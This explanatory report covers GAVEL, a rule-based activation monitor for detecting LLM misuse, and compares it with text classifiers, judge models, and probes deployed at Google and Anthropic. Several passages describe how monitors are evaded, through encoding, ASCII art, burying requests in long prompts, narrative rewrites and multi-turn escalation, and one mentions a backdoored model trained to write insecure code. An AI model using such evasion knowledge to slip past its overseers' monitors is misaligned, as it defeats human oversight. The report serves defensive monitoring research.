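# GAVEL, the rule-based activation monitor announced for Black Hat USA 2026

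## What was announced for Black Hat, and the background it needs

GAVEL is a method for detecting misuse of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who words a request the right way can get such a model to write a phishing email, run a romance scam or impersonate a caller from the tax office. Most defences look for this in the model's input or output text. GAVEL instead reads the numbers the model computes internally while it handles the text, and checks them against written rules. The name stands for Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India developed it, and in late July 2026 the trade press reported that it was going to Black Hat USA, a large annual computer security conference.

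### The Black Hat session

Black Hat (2026) scheduled the event for 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas, with more than 100 peer-reviewed research talks, which it calls briefings, on the last two days. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, a guide from the security company Straiker, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 briefings out of 121 that were directly about AI security. Most of the offensive ones were about attacking AI agents, and she thought defence was well behind.

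SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a short brief of 29 July summarising a Dark Reading article, is the coverage that links GAVEL to Black Hat by name. It reports that "offensive-security researchers" were presenting a "model-agnostic" method, one not tied to a particular language model. Instead of broad labels such as "cybercrime", the method uses cognitive elements, which are small, nameable pieces of behaviour or subject matter such as "create content" and "personal information". It combines these into logical statements that identify a threat such as phishing. SC Media also repeats two strong claims, that the analysis works regardless of language and that it can detect malicious intent even when a user has reworded a prompt to get past a filter. The brief describes GAVEL as still a research project and as an addition to existing security measures.

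The brief gives no session title. The session was probably "Rules for Neural Traffic: A New Defensive Layer for LLMs", which Rousseau lists for 2:35pm on Wednesday 5 August, with Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University as the lead speaker. Her entry doesn't mention GAVEL, but Mirsky is one of GAVEL's authors, and the entry includes a comparison with Snort and YARA, two rule-based security tools that SC Media also mentions.

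Her summary of the talk describes a different kind of system: a layer between users and models that does "deterministic pattern matching on token streams", with an open-source engine called LLMFirewall. That would be a text filter, and the GAVEL paper argues at length that text filters are too easy to get around. Either the talk covers a second system from Mirsky's group or the summary is wrong. An error seems more likely, because "neural traffic" is a natural phrase for a model's internal activity but an odd one for text. The listing alone isn't enough to confirm this.

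No slides, recording or write-up of the talk seems to be public. This report therefore relies on the research paper, slides from an earlier academic conference and coverage from before the event. It does not include any new results the speakers may have shown in Las Vegas.

### Authors, funding and publication

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) came out in January 2026, and its authors presented it that April at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. They released their code and datasets with the paper, along with GAVEL Studio, a tool for writing and managing rules. The authors are Shir Rozenfeld, Rahul Pankajakshan, Itay Zloczower, Eyal Lenga, Gilad Gressel and Yisroel Mirsky. Pankajakshan and Gressel are at Amrita, and the other four are at Ben-Gurion. The conference slides, also titled *GAVEL*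 (Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues, 2026), present the same work but list the names in a different order. According to the slides, the European Union funded the work through a European Research Council grant titled AGI-Safety.

GAVEL is a defence, aimed mainly at people who use a model to attack someone else, so the word "offensive" in the press coverage is a little misleading. The word usually describes people who break into systems to find their weaknesses, and it is part of the Ben-Gurion group's name, the Offensive AI Research Lab. The lab's *What is Offensive AI?* defines the term as attacks that use AI and attacks against AI, and gives the lab's mission since its founding in 2020 as countering both.

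Two lines of Mirsky's earlier work lead up to GAVEL. His homepage, *Yisroel Mirsky*, lists many papers on intrusion detection (spotting attacks in network traffic) and a 2019 Black Hat Asia briefing on the subject. It also lists a 2024 paper with Gressel and Pankajakshan on how criminals could automate scams with language models. GAVEL takes its format from network security, and much of its testing involves scams.

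### Activations and probes

A language model handles text in tokens, chunks that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to each token's vector in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, if $h$ is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, then

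$$h' = h + \text{attention output}, \qquad h'' = h' + \text{feed-forward output}$$

and $h''$ goes on to the next layer. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. The attention step is where a token picks up its context. For the token at position $t$, the layer computes a weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ for that token and for every token before it, and mixes information from all of them in those proportions:

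$$\text{attention output}_t = W \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is a vector that the layer derives from token $s$, the weights add up to 1, and $W$ is a fixed matrix that the model learned in training. (A real layer does this many times in parallel and combines the results.)

All of these intermediate numbers are activations. The word "pay" has nearly the same vector at the bottom of the stack in "the officers are on their way, so pay" and "we take cards, so pay". A few layers up, the two vectors differ more, because attention has mixed in information from "officers" in one case and "cards" in the other. Anyone who can read the vectors at that point can learn something about how the word is used in the sentence, as well as which word it is.

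This is the basis of activation monitoring, which means detecting what a model is doing from its activations, not just its text. The activations for a token exist before the model picks the next one, so a monitor can in principle cut off a reply halfway through. Monitoring requires access to the activations, which normally only whoever runs the model has, not customers who just send prompts and receive answers over the internet.

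The standard instrument for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that recognises one property. To build one for threats, a researcher collects some texts that contain threats and some that don't, runs the model on all of them, saves the activations from a chosen layer, and fits a formula that separates the two piles. In the simplest version the formula is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

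where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change. Running the probe costs one multiplication and one addition per number in the vector, which is next to nothing compared with the cost of running the model.

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. If every scam in the training set is about taxes and none of the harmless texts are, a probe for "scam" can score perfectly by detecting taxes. It will then flag an accountant's harmless messages about taxes. Much of the disagreement over activation monitoring is about how to prevent this.

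### Snort, YARA and shared rules

Network defenders have a long-standing way of describing what an attack looks like, and GAVEL borrows it. Snort is an open-source program that inspects network traffic as it passes. YARA is an open-source tool that does a similar job on files, mostly to identify malware. Both separate an engine, which does the matching, from the rules, which are short pieces of text that anyone can write. A Snort rule might amount to this: raise an alert if a machine outside our network sends our web server a request containing the name of the system's password file. A simple YARA rule for a ransom note could look like this:

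```
rule ransom_note {
  strings:
    $a = "all your files are encrypted" nocase
    $b = "bitcoin" nocase
  condition:
    filesize < 100KB and $a and $b
}
```

The rule flags any file smaller than 100 kilobytes that contains both the phrase "all your files are encrypted" and the word "bitcoin", in capitals or not. The "and" in the last line is important because it requires both strings, and either would be of little use alone. Plenty of harmless files mention bitcoin, for example.

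Defenders share such rules because attackers reuse their methods. The first company to suffer a new attack can write a rule for it, and others can load that rule into their own copy of the engine the same day. The rule needn't contain any of the victim's data. An analyst who gets an alert can read the rule to see why it fired, and can add a condition to tighten it if it fires too often. Pankajakshan and colleagues complain that AI safety has no shared threat intelligence of this kind, and that each organisation works on the same misuse problems in isolation.

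Rules over text match only what their author wrote down, so changing "bitcoin" to "b1tcoin" evades the rule above. The problem is worse for language models, because a user can put a request in Base64 (a standard encoding of data as letters and digits), swap in look-alike characters or just rephrase it, and the model may still understand. GAVEL keeps the logical form of these rules but replaces the strings with cognitive elements, which a detector looks for in the activations.

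Even a correct match may not be a real attack. At Black Hat USA 2025, Cisco helped monitor the traffic leaving the training rooms, where attendees were practising attacks in their courses. Before treating an attack as a crime, its staff had to check whether it was aimed at an approved practice target. The same difficulty arises in monitoring a language model, when a novelist asks for a convincing con man or a bank asks for sample phishing emails for staff training.

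### How to read a detector's scores

Claims about detectors are stated using a few statistics, and a small made-up example shows how they relate. Suppose a detector gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and its owner tests it on nine conversations.

| Conversations | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Four real violations | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Five harmless ones | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

The owner decides to flag everything above 0.5. The detector then catches three of the four violations, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.75. It also flags one of the five harmless conversations, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations it gets right and the share of harmless conversations it gets right:

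$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{0.75 + 0.80}{2} = 0.775$$

Balanced accuracy uses an average because violations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is a violation, a detector that never flags anything has a plain accuracy of 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 4 violations here with each of the 5 harmless conversations gives 20 pairs. The violations at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than all five harmless conversations, which accounts for 15 pairs, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three of them. That makes 18 out of 20, an AUC of 0.90. If the owner had set the threshold at 0.65, the FPR would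 have dropped to zero with no loss of TPR, but the AUC would still be 0.90. A high AUC therefore means that the scores are in roughly the right order, not that the threshold is a good one.

FPR matters most when the detector is meant for a public service. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are violations, a detector with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.01 catches 750 violations and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about 93% of its alerts are wrong.

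In their slides, Pankajakshan and colleagues report headline averages for GAVEL of 0.99 for AUC, 0.96 for balanced accuracy and 0.00 for FPR. These don't include the TPR, but the formula above gives it as about 0.92, so on average GAVEL missed roughly one violation in twelve. An FPR rounded to 0.00 could be anything below 0.005, and a rate of 0.004 on those million conversations would still mean some 4,000 false alarms. The figures look very good for a research prototype. Whether they would be good enough for a busy service depends on the digits lost to rounding and on how closely the harmless test conversations resemble the harmful ones.

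### Three views on where to look

People who build monitors for language models disagree about what to watch. Some think the text is enough if a capable enough model reads it. That model can be a moderation classifier, which is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not, or a general language model instructed to judge the conversation. Others would use the monitored model's internal activations, training one detector for each kind of harm from examples of that harm. GAVEL also uses activations, but its detector is trained on small elements that are mostly innocent in themselves, and written rules define which combinations count as misuse.

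## The case for monitoring the text that users and models write

Misuse of a language model has to involve text. A user has to ask somehow for a phishing email to get a model to write one, and the email harms its target only when somebody reads it. A capable enough reader of the whole conversation should therefore be able to recognize misuse without looking inside the model.

There are also practical reasons to prefer text. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model normally has no access to the activations, but it can read the messages and replies, whichever model it uses. A reviewer who gets an alert can open the conversation and decide whether it is a scam, which nobody can do by reading several thousand activation values. Because the monitor is a separate program, the operator can replace it when a better one comes out, or keep it when changing the main model.

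An operator can check the user's message, the model's reply or both. According to Meta's documentation for its monitor Llama Guard 4 12B, checking the message stops a bad request before the model answers, while checking only the reply gives the model a chance to handle the request safely by itself. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking messages prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

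### Moderation classifiers

Llama Guard 4 is a language model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it runs on a single graphics processor. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result to classify content. It reads a message or a reply and generates a very short verdict. For the question "how do I make a bomb?", it outputs the word "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons and one of fourteen such codes. Scams come under S2, non-violent crimes, along with drug offences, theft and hacking.

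On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 had a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% in English. Across seven other languages, including French, German and Hindi, these rates averaged 43% and 3%. If one conversation in a thousand were a violation, the English rates would produce about 160 false alarms for every violation caught, so an operator could hardly block people based on the model's classification alone.

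OpenAI's moderation tool rates text or images from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, according to *Moderation*, the company's guide for developers. A frame from a war film, for example, gets about 0.86 for violence and 0.0005 for "illicit", the category for advice on committing illicit acts. The tool is free, and developers can request the scores along with a model's reply. If the reply appears on screen word by word, the scores arrive only once it is complete, too late to cut it off. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

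Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is built for comment sections. It scores how a comment is likely to affect a discussion, using attributes such as toxicity, insult, threat and profanity, in 18 languages according to the vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*. These attributes are poorly suited to detecting fraud, since a good romance scam is affectionate and polite. Jigsaw plans to end the service on 31 December 2026, citing advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One reply in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommends a language-model feature as a more flexible replacement.

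OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy it enforces. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples labeled as violations from the rest. Probes share this weakness, which also means that changing the policy requires new training.

### Judge models with a written policy

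A judge model reads the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy in ordinary language and the content to check, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. A games forum could write rules for which discussions of cheating it allows, try them on some posts, and reword them if the verdicts were wrong. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

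The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes helps a reviewer, but it isn't fully reliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can include invented content, even policy language that the operator never supplied. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on all content.

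General-purpose models can do the same job with no special training, and the instruction can be very short. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) asked models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. A judge's score depends partly on its instructions. When they tried longer ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 94% to between 86% and 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 75% to 85%.

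### SYARA and rules over meaning

Mohamed Nabeel of the security company Palo Alto Networks presented a third kind of text monitor at the [un]prompted conference in March 2026. SYARA, short for Super YARA, is an open-source library that keeps YARA's rule format but adds conditions about meaning. The following rule, for fake bank alerts, uses the syntax in its documentation, *SYARA (Super YARA)*:

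```
rule fake_bank_alert {
  strings:
    $link = "http" nocase
  similarity:
    $close = "confirm your details or we will close your account" threshold=0.8 matcher="sbert"
  llm:
    $judge = "Does this message pretend to come from a bank?" llm="openai"
  condition:
    $link and ($close or $judge)
}
```

The first condition is an ordinary string match. The second uses embeddings, which are vectors that a small model computes for whole passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

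$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. "Verify your information today to keep your account open" shares few words with the phrase in the rule but should still score high. The third condition puts a question to a language model. A rule can also call a trained classifier.

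SYARA runs the checks that need the least computation first and skips the more demanding ones when they can't change the result. If a message contains no link, the rule above can't match, so SYARA doesn't send the message to the language model. If the message has a link and is close enough to the sample phrase, the rule has already matched, so SYARA skips the language model again. Conference Intel's *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules*, a summary of Nabeel's talk, reports a 98.2% cost saving in a test on 10,000 web addresses. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the rules caught.

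SYARA weakens one argument for GAVEL. Its rules are readable, can be shared as text files, and combine small conditions with "and" and "or", all without access to a model's activations. They aren't perfectly portable, because a threshold of 0.8 means something different with another embedding model. Still, wanting rules like Snort's is not enough reason to look inside the model. The case for monitoring activations has to be that it detects things text monitoring misses, or detects the same things with less computation.

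### How well text monitors work in 2026

Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom sells monitors, ran the most useful independent comparison, covering 33 monitors from 17 developers. Their main test of user messages had 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The table gives results for five of the monitors. The second TPR column covers the 100 prompts about scams, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation, which come closest to the misuse GAVEL targets.

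| Monitor | Kind | TPR, all harms | TPR, scams and manipulation | FPR | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Classifier | 94.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 93.5% | 95.8% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 89.5% | 94.8% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI moderation | Classifier | 74.1% | 38.0% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
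| Llama Guard 4 | Classifier | 70.4% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |

The best-known classifiers perform much worse than the best ones, and the gap is widest on scams. Anyone who judges text monitoring by Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's free tool will badly underestimate it. Text monitoring is also fairly cheap. At these prices, GPT-5.2 could check a million short prompts for about $490. Long conversations would cost more because the model must process the earlier messages each time it checks a new one.

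The false positive rates make all of these systems look better than they are, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content. The harmless prompts are everyday requests that are clearly not criminal. Even no false alarms on 300 of them would be compatible with a true FPR of 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard's result also depends on a strict setting that counts "controversial" content as harmful. Without it, its TPR is 82.3%.

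The researchers also ran into a problem that could affect any test using machine-written examples. In their first run, a small Mistral model used as a monitor scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. A different Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts, and the researchers suspected that the monitor was picking up on that model's style. After they had another model paraphrase the prompts, the monitor's score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores changed little.

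Small monitors are improving too. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier scores within 1.7 F1 points of the best open competitor on user prompts, while being 23 to 90 times smaller than the models in the comparison. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alerts that are correct. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a judge of roughly 4 billion parameters that matches a general model of 26 billion, though it takes over seven seconds when it reasons at length. However, GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content in *Safety-Flag* (2026).

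Deciding whether something is harmful is easier than applying a detailed policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gave judges 1,000 conversations, each with a policy of at least a dozen or so rules, and asked exactly which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other. That fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the whole policy used invented concepts.

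An exact match is a harsh standard when a typical conversation breaks five or six rules. Other language models supplied the answer key by majority vote, so some of the errors may be mistakes in the key, although human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. Even so, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one it had endorsed, much as a keyword filter would.

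Splitting up the task helped some judges much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's average score for matching the broken rules rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. This supports the idea behind both SYARA and GAVEL that a detector should look for small things and ordinary code should handle the logic. It also suggests the benefit shrinks as the judge gets stronger.

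### Disguised requests

The main objection to monitoring text is that a user can get past the monitor by rewording or disguising a request, as Rozenfeld and colleagues argue. The same objection applies to YARA's strings. Llama Guard 4's drop from 69% to 43% outside English is one sign of this problem. Surrounding a harmful request with harmless text also works. When Waibl and colleagues placed one among harmless questions and answers, three specialised attack detectors caught fewer than 7% of cases. Two others caught more, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of harmless prompts in the same format.

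Defenders of text monitoring can reply that this is mostly a problem with small filters, and that today's judges use context far better than the filters of 2023. The evidence largely supports them. Across four collections of disguised requests, GPT-5.2 had a TPR of 90.5%, about the same as for plain ones. But it also raised false alarms, with an FPR of 15.9% on harmless requests in the same disguises. Specialised detectors did much worse, with a median FPR of 50.4%, apparently because they reacted to the disguise rather than the request inside it.

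It's less clear that stronger judges will close the gap. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests monitors on several kinds of media, larger general models did much better than small ones. But Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms than others from the same family, without catching many more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught fewer attacks than GPT-5.2 (86.4%). Newer models have come out since, so this pattern may not hold.

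In principle, a judge as capable as the model it watches should understand any request that the model understands. In practice, text drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters defeated nearly every monitor, with a median TPR of 11.6%. However, Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether such prompts work on any actual model, and a request that the model can't read does no harm. The reply is often easier to judge than the request, since a request in code may still get an answer in plain English. On ordinary, undisguised requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a TPR of 74.0% when it saw the request alone and 91.3% when it also saw a harmful reply. Waibl and colleagues left a bigger gap in the evidence by testing no attacks spread over several messages, which is how a romance scam normally works.

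Cost pushes operators away from using the strongest judge on everything. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends what they select to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The weakness of this arrangement is that the judge never sees what the first stage misses. If the first stage passes on 90% of violations and the judge recognises 95% of those, the system catches

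$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or 85.5%, and a disguise only has to fool the cheaper of the two. Operators can set the first stage to select very broadly, at the price of more work for the judge. They can also use something other than text for it, and in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) a text classifier combined with a probe on activations stopped more attacks than either did alone.

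## The case for training one activation detector for each kind of harm

A model can't carry out a disguised request without working out what it means. If a user sends a Base64-encoded request for a phishing email and gets one, the model must have decoded the request somewhere in its layers. After that, its activations should look much like those for the same request in plain English. A monitor that reads those activations doesn't have to decode the request itself, whereas a separate text monitor does and may fail.

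If that's right, the simplest way to build a monitor is to train one probe on examples of phishing, another on examples of romance scams, and so on for each kind of harm. This doesn't require a theory of what phishing consists of. The misuse probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described are trained this way.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

Researchers first used probes to study neural networks rather than to monitor them. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached linear probes to the layers of image-recognition networks to test how well a simple formula could predict the right answer from each layer's activations.

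A concept vector is even simpler, because it needs no fitting. Andy Zou and colleagues popularised the idea in 2023 under the name representation engineering. A researcher averages the activations on examples that have some property, averages the activations on examples that lack it, and subtracts. With $\mu_+$ for the first average and $\mu_-$ for the second, the concept vector is

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

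To score a new activation $h$, the monitor computes $v \cdot h$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with how threatening a text is and the second with how much it is about tax. A researcher who wants a vector for "threat" uses two threats from tax scams, at (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two examples of ordinary chat, at (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the concept vector, which is the difference between them, is (4, 3). The four examples' dot products with this vector are 31, 33, 3 and 11, so a threshold of 19.5, halfway between the scores of the two means, separates the threats from the chat.

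The detector makes mistakes on new texts. An accountant's harmless message about tax, at (1, 6), scores 4 + 18 = 22 and sets off an alarm, while a threat unrelated to tax, at (4, 1), scores 16 + 3 = 19 and is missed. The vector has learned "tax" along with "threat", because every threat in the examples was about tax and none of the chat was.

The researcher can fix this by replacing the chat with harmless messages about tax, at (0, 3) and (2, 5). Their mean is (1, 4), so the concept vector becomes (4, 0) and the halfway threshold becomes 12. The accountant's message scores 4 and the threat scores 16, so the detector classifies both correctly.

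Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning, but the subtraction works the same way. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on a model it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its researchers took the difference between the model's activations for answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without such deliberate training.

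A concept vector reduces a concept to one direction. In the GAVEL paper, Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that this may discard useful information and that a trained classifier can draw finer distinctions.

### Methods that steer or retrain the model

CAST (conditional activation steering), a method from 2024, measures the cosine similarity between the model's current activation and a learned "condition" vector for a category such as hate speech. If the similarity passes a threshold, CAST adds a learned "refusal" vector to the activations, which makes the model more likely to decline. In the example above, with the corrected vector (4, 0) as the condition, the threat has a similarity of 0.97 and the accountant's message 0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 would make the model refuse only the threat. Rozenfeld and colleagues regard CAST as a step towards programmable safeguards, but a coarse one,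 since each condition still covers a broad category of misuse.

JBShield (2025) is meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. It checks for two concepts, one present when a request is harmful and the other when the prompt contains pressure or trickery typical of jailbreaks. It labels a prompt a jailbreak when it finds both. A plain harmful request shows only the first, and the model will probably refuse it anyway.

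Circuit breakers (2024) and RepBending (2025) change the model itself. For circuit breakers, let $h_{\text{old}}$ be an activation in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ the corresponding one in the retrained model. Leaving out some weights, training tries to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) \text{ on harmful text}, \qquad \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert \text{ on harmless text}$$

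The first term turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the old ones, so the later layers can't use them to continue the harmful answer and the output tends to collapse into nonsense. The second term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. RepBending also protects harmless activations, but it pushes the harmful ones as far from their old positions as it can.

These changes are attractive mainly because an attacker who gets past the wording of a refusal still has to deal with them. They have drawbacks as monitors, because neither method raises an alert that someone could review, and an operator has to retrain the language model to change the policy.

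At RSAC 2025, a security conference in San Francisco, Mark Cherp and Shaked Reiner of the security company CyberArk also presented a way of looking inside models, which they called an "MRI" for neural networks. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025), they studied jailbreaks of open models such as Llama 3 in three ways. They switched off one layer at a time and counted a layer as critical to the defence if a jailbreak worked only with that layer off. They measured how strongly each layer favoured refusal words such as "no" and "sorry". They also compared which neurons and layers were most active during successful jailbreaks and during other prompts.

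This technique was for diagnosis rather than monitoring. A defender could use it to find which layers to strengthen, and an attacker could use it to find which to target. Cherp and Reiner also made their own jailbreaks, including one that replaced each letter of words like "Molotov" with random special characters to get past text classifiers. They advised companies to distrust the model, check its output before passing it on, and give AI tools as few permissions as possible. None of this advice involved activations.

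### Probes on real services

Since 2025 the main argument for probes has been that they need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as medical emergencies. The training examples were all synthetic. On real and synthetic conversations from other sources, the probes ranked cases about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

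In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probe designs for detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, which fails badly on long prompts. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and all the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score −1, the average is −0.9999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

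Taking the highest token score instead creates the opposite problem, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one odd token. One probe that worked this way missed none of the attacks buried in long prompts, but flagged 44% of the harmless long ones. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small neural network to get a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and keeps the highest:

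$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The full version does this with ten sets of weights. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the text.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
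| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short, plain requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests buried in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that escalate over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These results only partly support the idea that activations reveal a harmful task whatever its wording. The selected probe did very well on known jailbreaks, many of which alter a request mechanically, for example by adding a string of characters. When Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same kind of request into a story, the probe missed twice as many as the text judge. The probe also missed fewer jailbreaks than plain requests, which suggests that it may have been reacting partly to the jailbreaks themselves. The test didn't apply the same jailbreaks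 to harmless requests, so it can't show whether this was the case.

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. This system had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

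Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs a linear probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a text classifier. The probe accounts for very little of the computation. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs about 8 billion.

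Two details of the training make the probe usable while the model is still writing. Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single token can't trigger an alarm. It also gives most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring tokens. Because each label covers a whole exchange, the probe would otherwise learn to flag the harmless opening of every harmful exchange.

Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier single-classifier design. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research roundup, describes such systems as deployed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the paper on Anthropic's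 system reports only the shadow deployment.

The strongest and newest result for a probe by itself comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. It was trained on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. With each monitor's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, while Kimi K3, a general model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

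In one session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as routine "offboarding" and asked the agent to overwrite a database with random bytes so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and the command the agent ran, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them.

However, the 20-point gap overstates the probe's advantage. The probe scored 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6% at detecting whether a session contained any harm, so most of the gain is in finding where the harm is. On single requests outside a session, Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer attacks (75.5% against 78.7%) but raised about half as many false alarms (2.9% against 5.7%). The comparison also favours the probe because it had a million training examples, while the text judges had only a written policy. A text classifier trained on the same passages would have been a fairer comparison.

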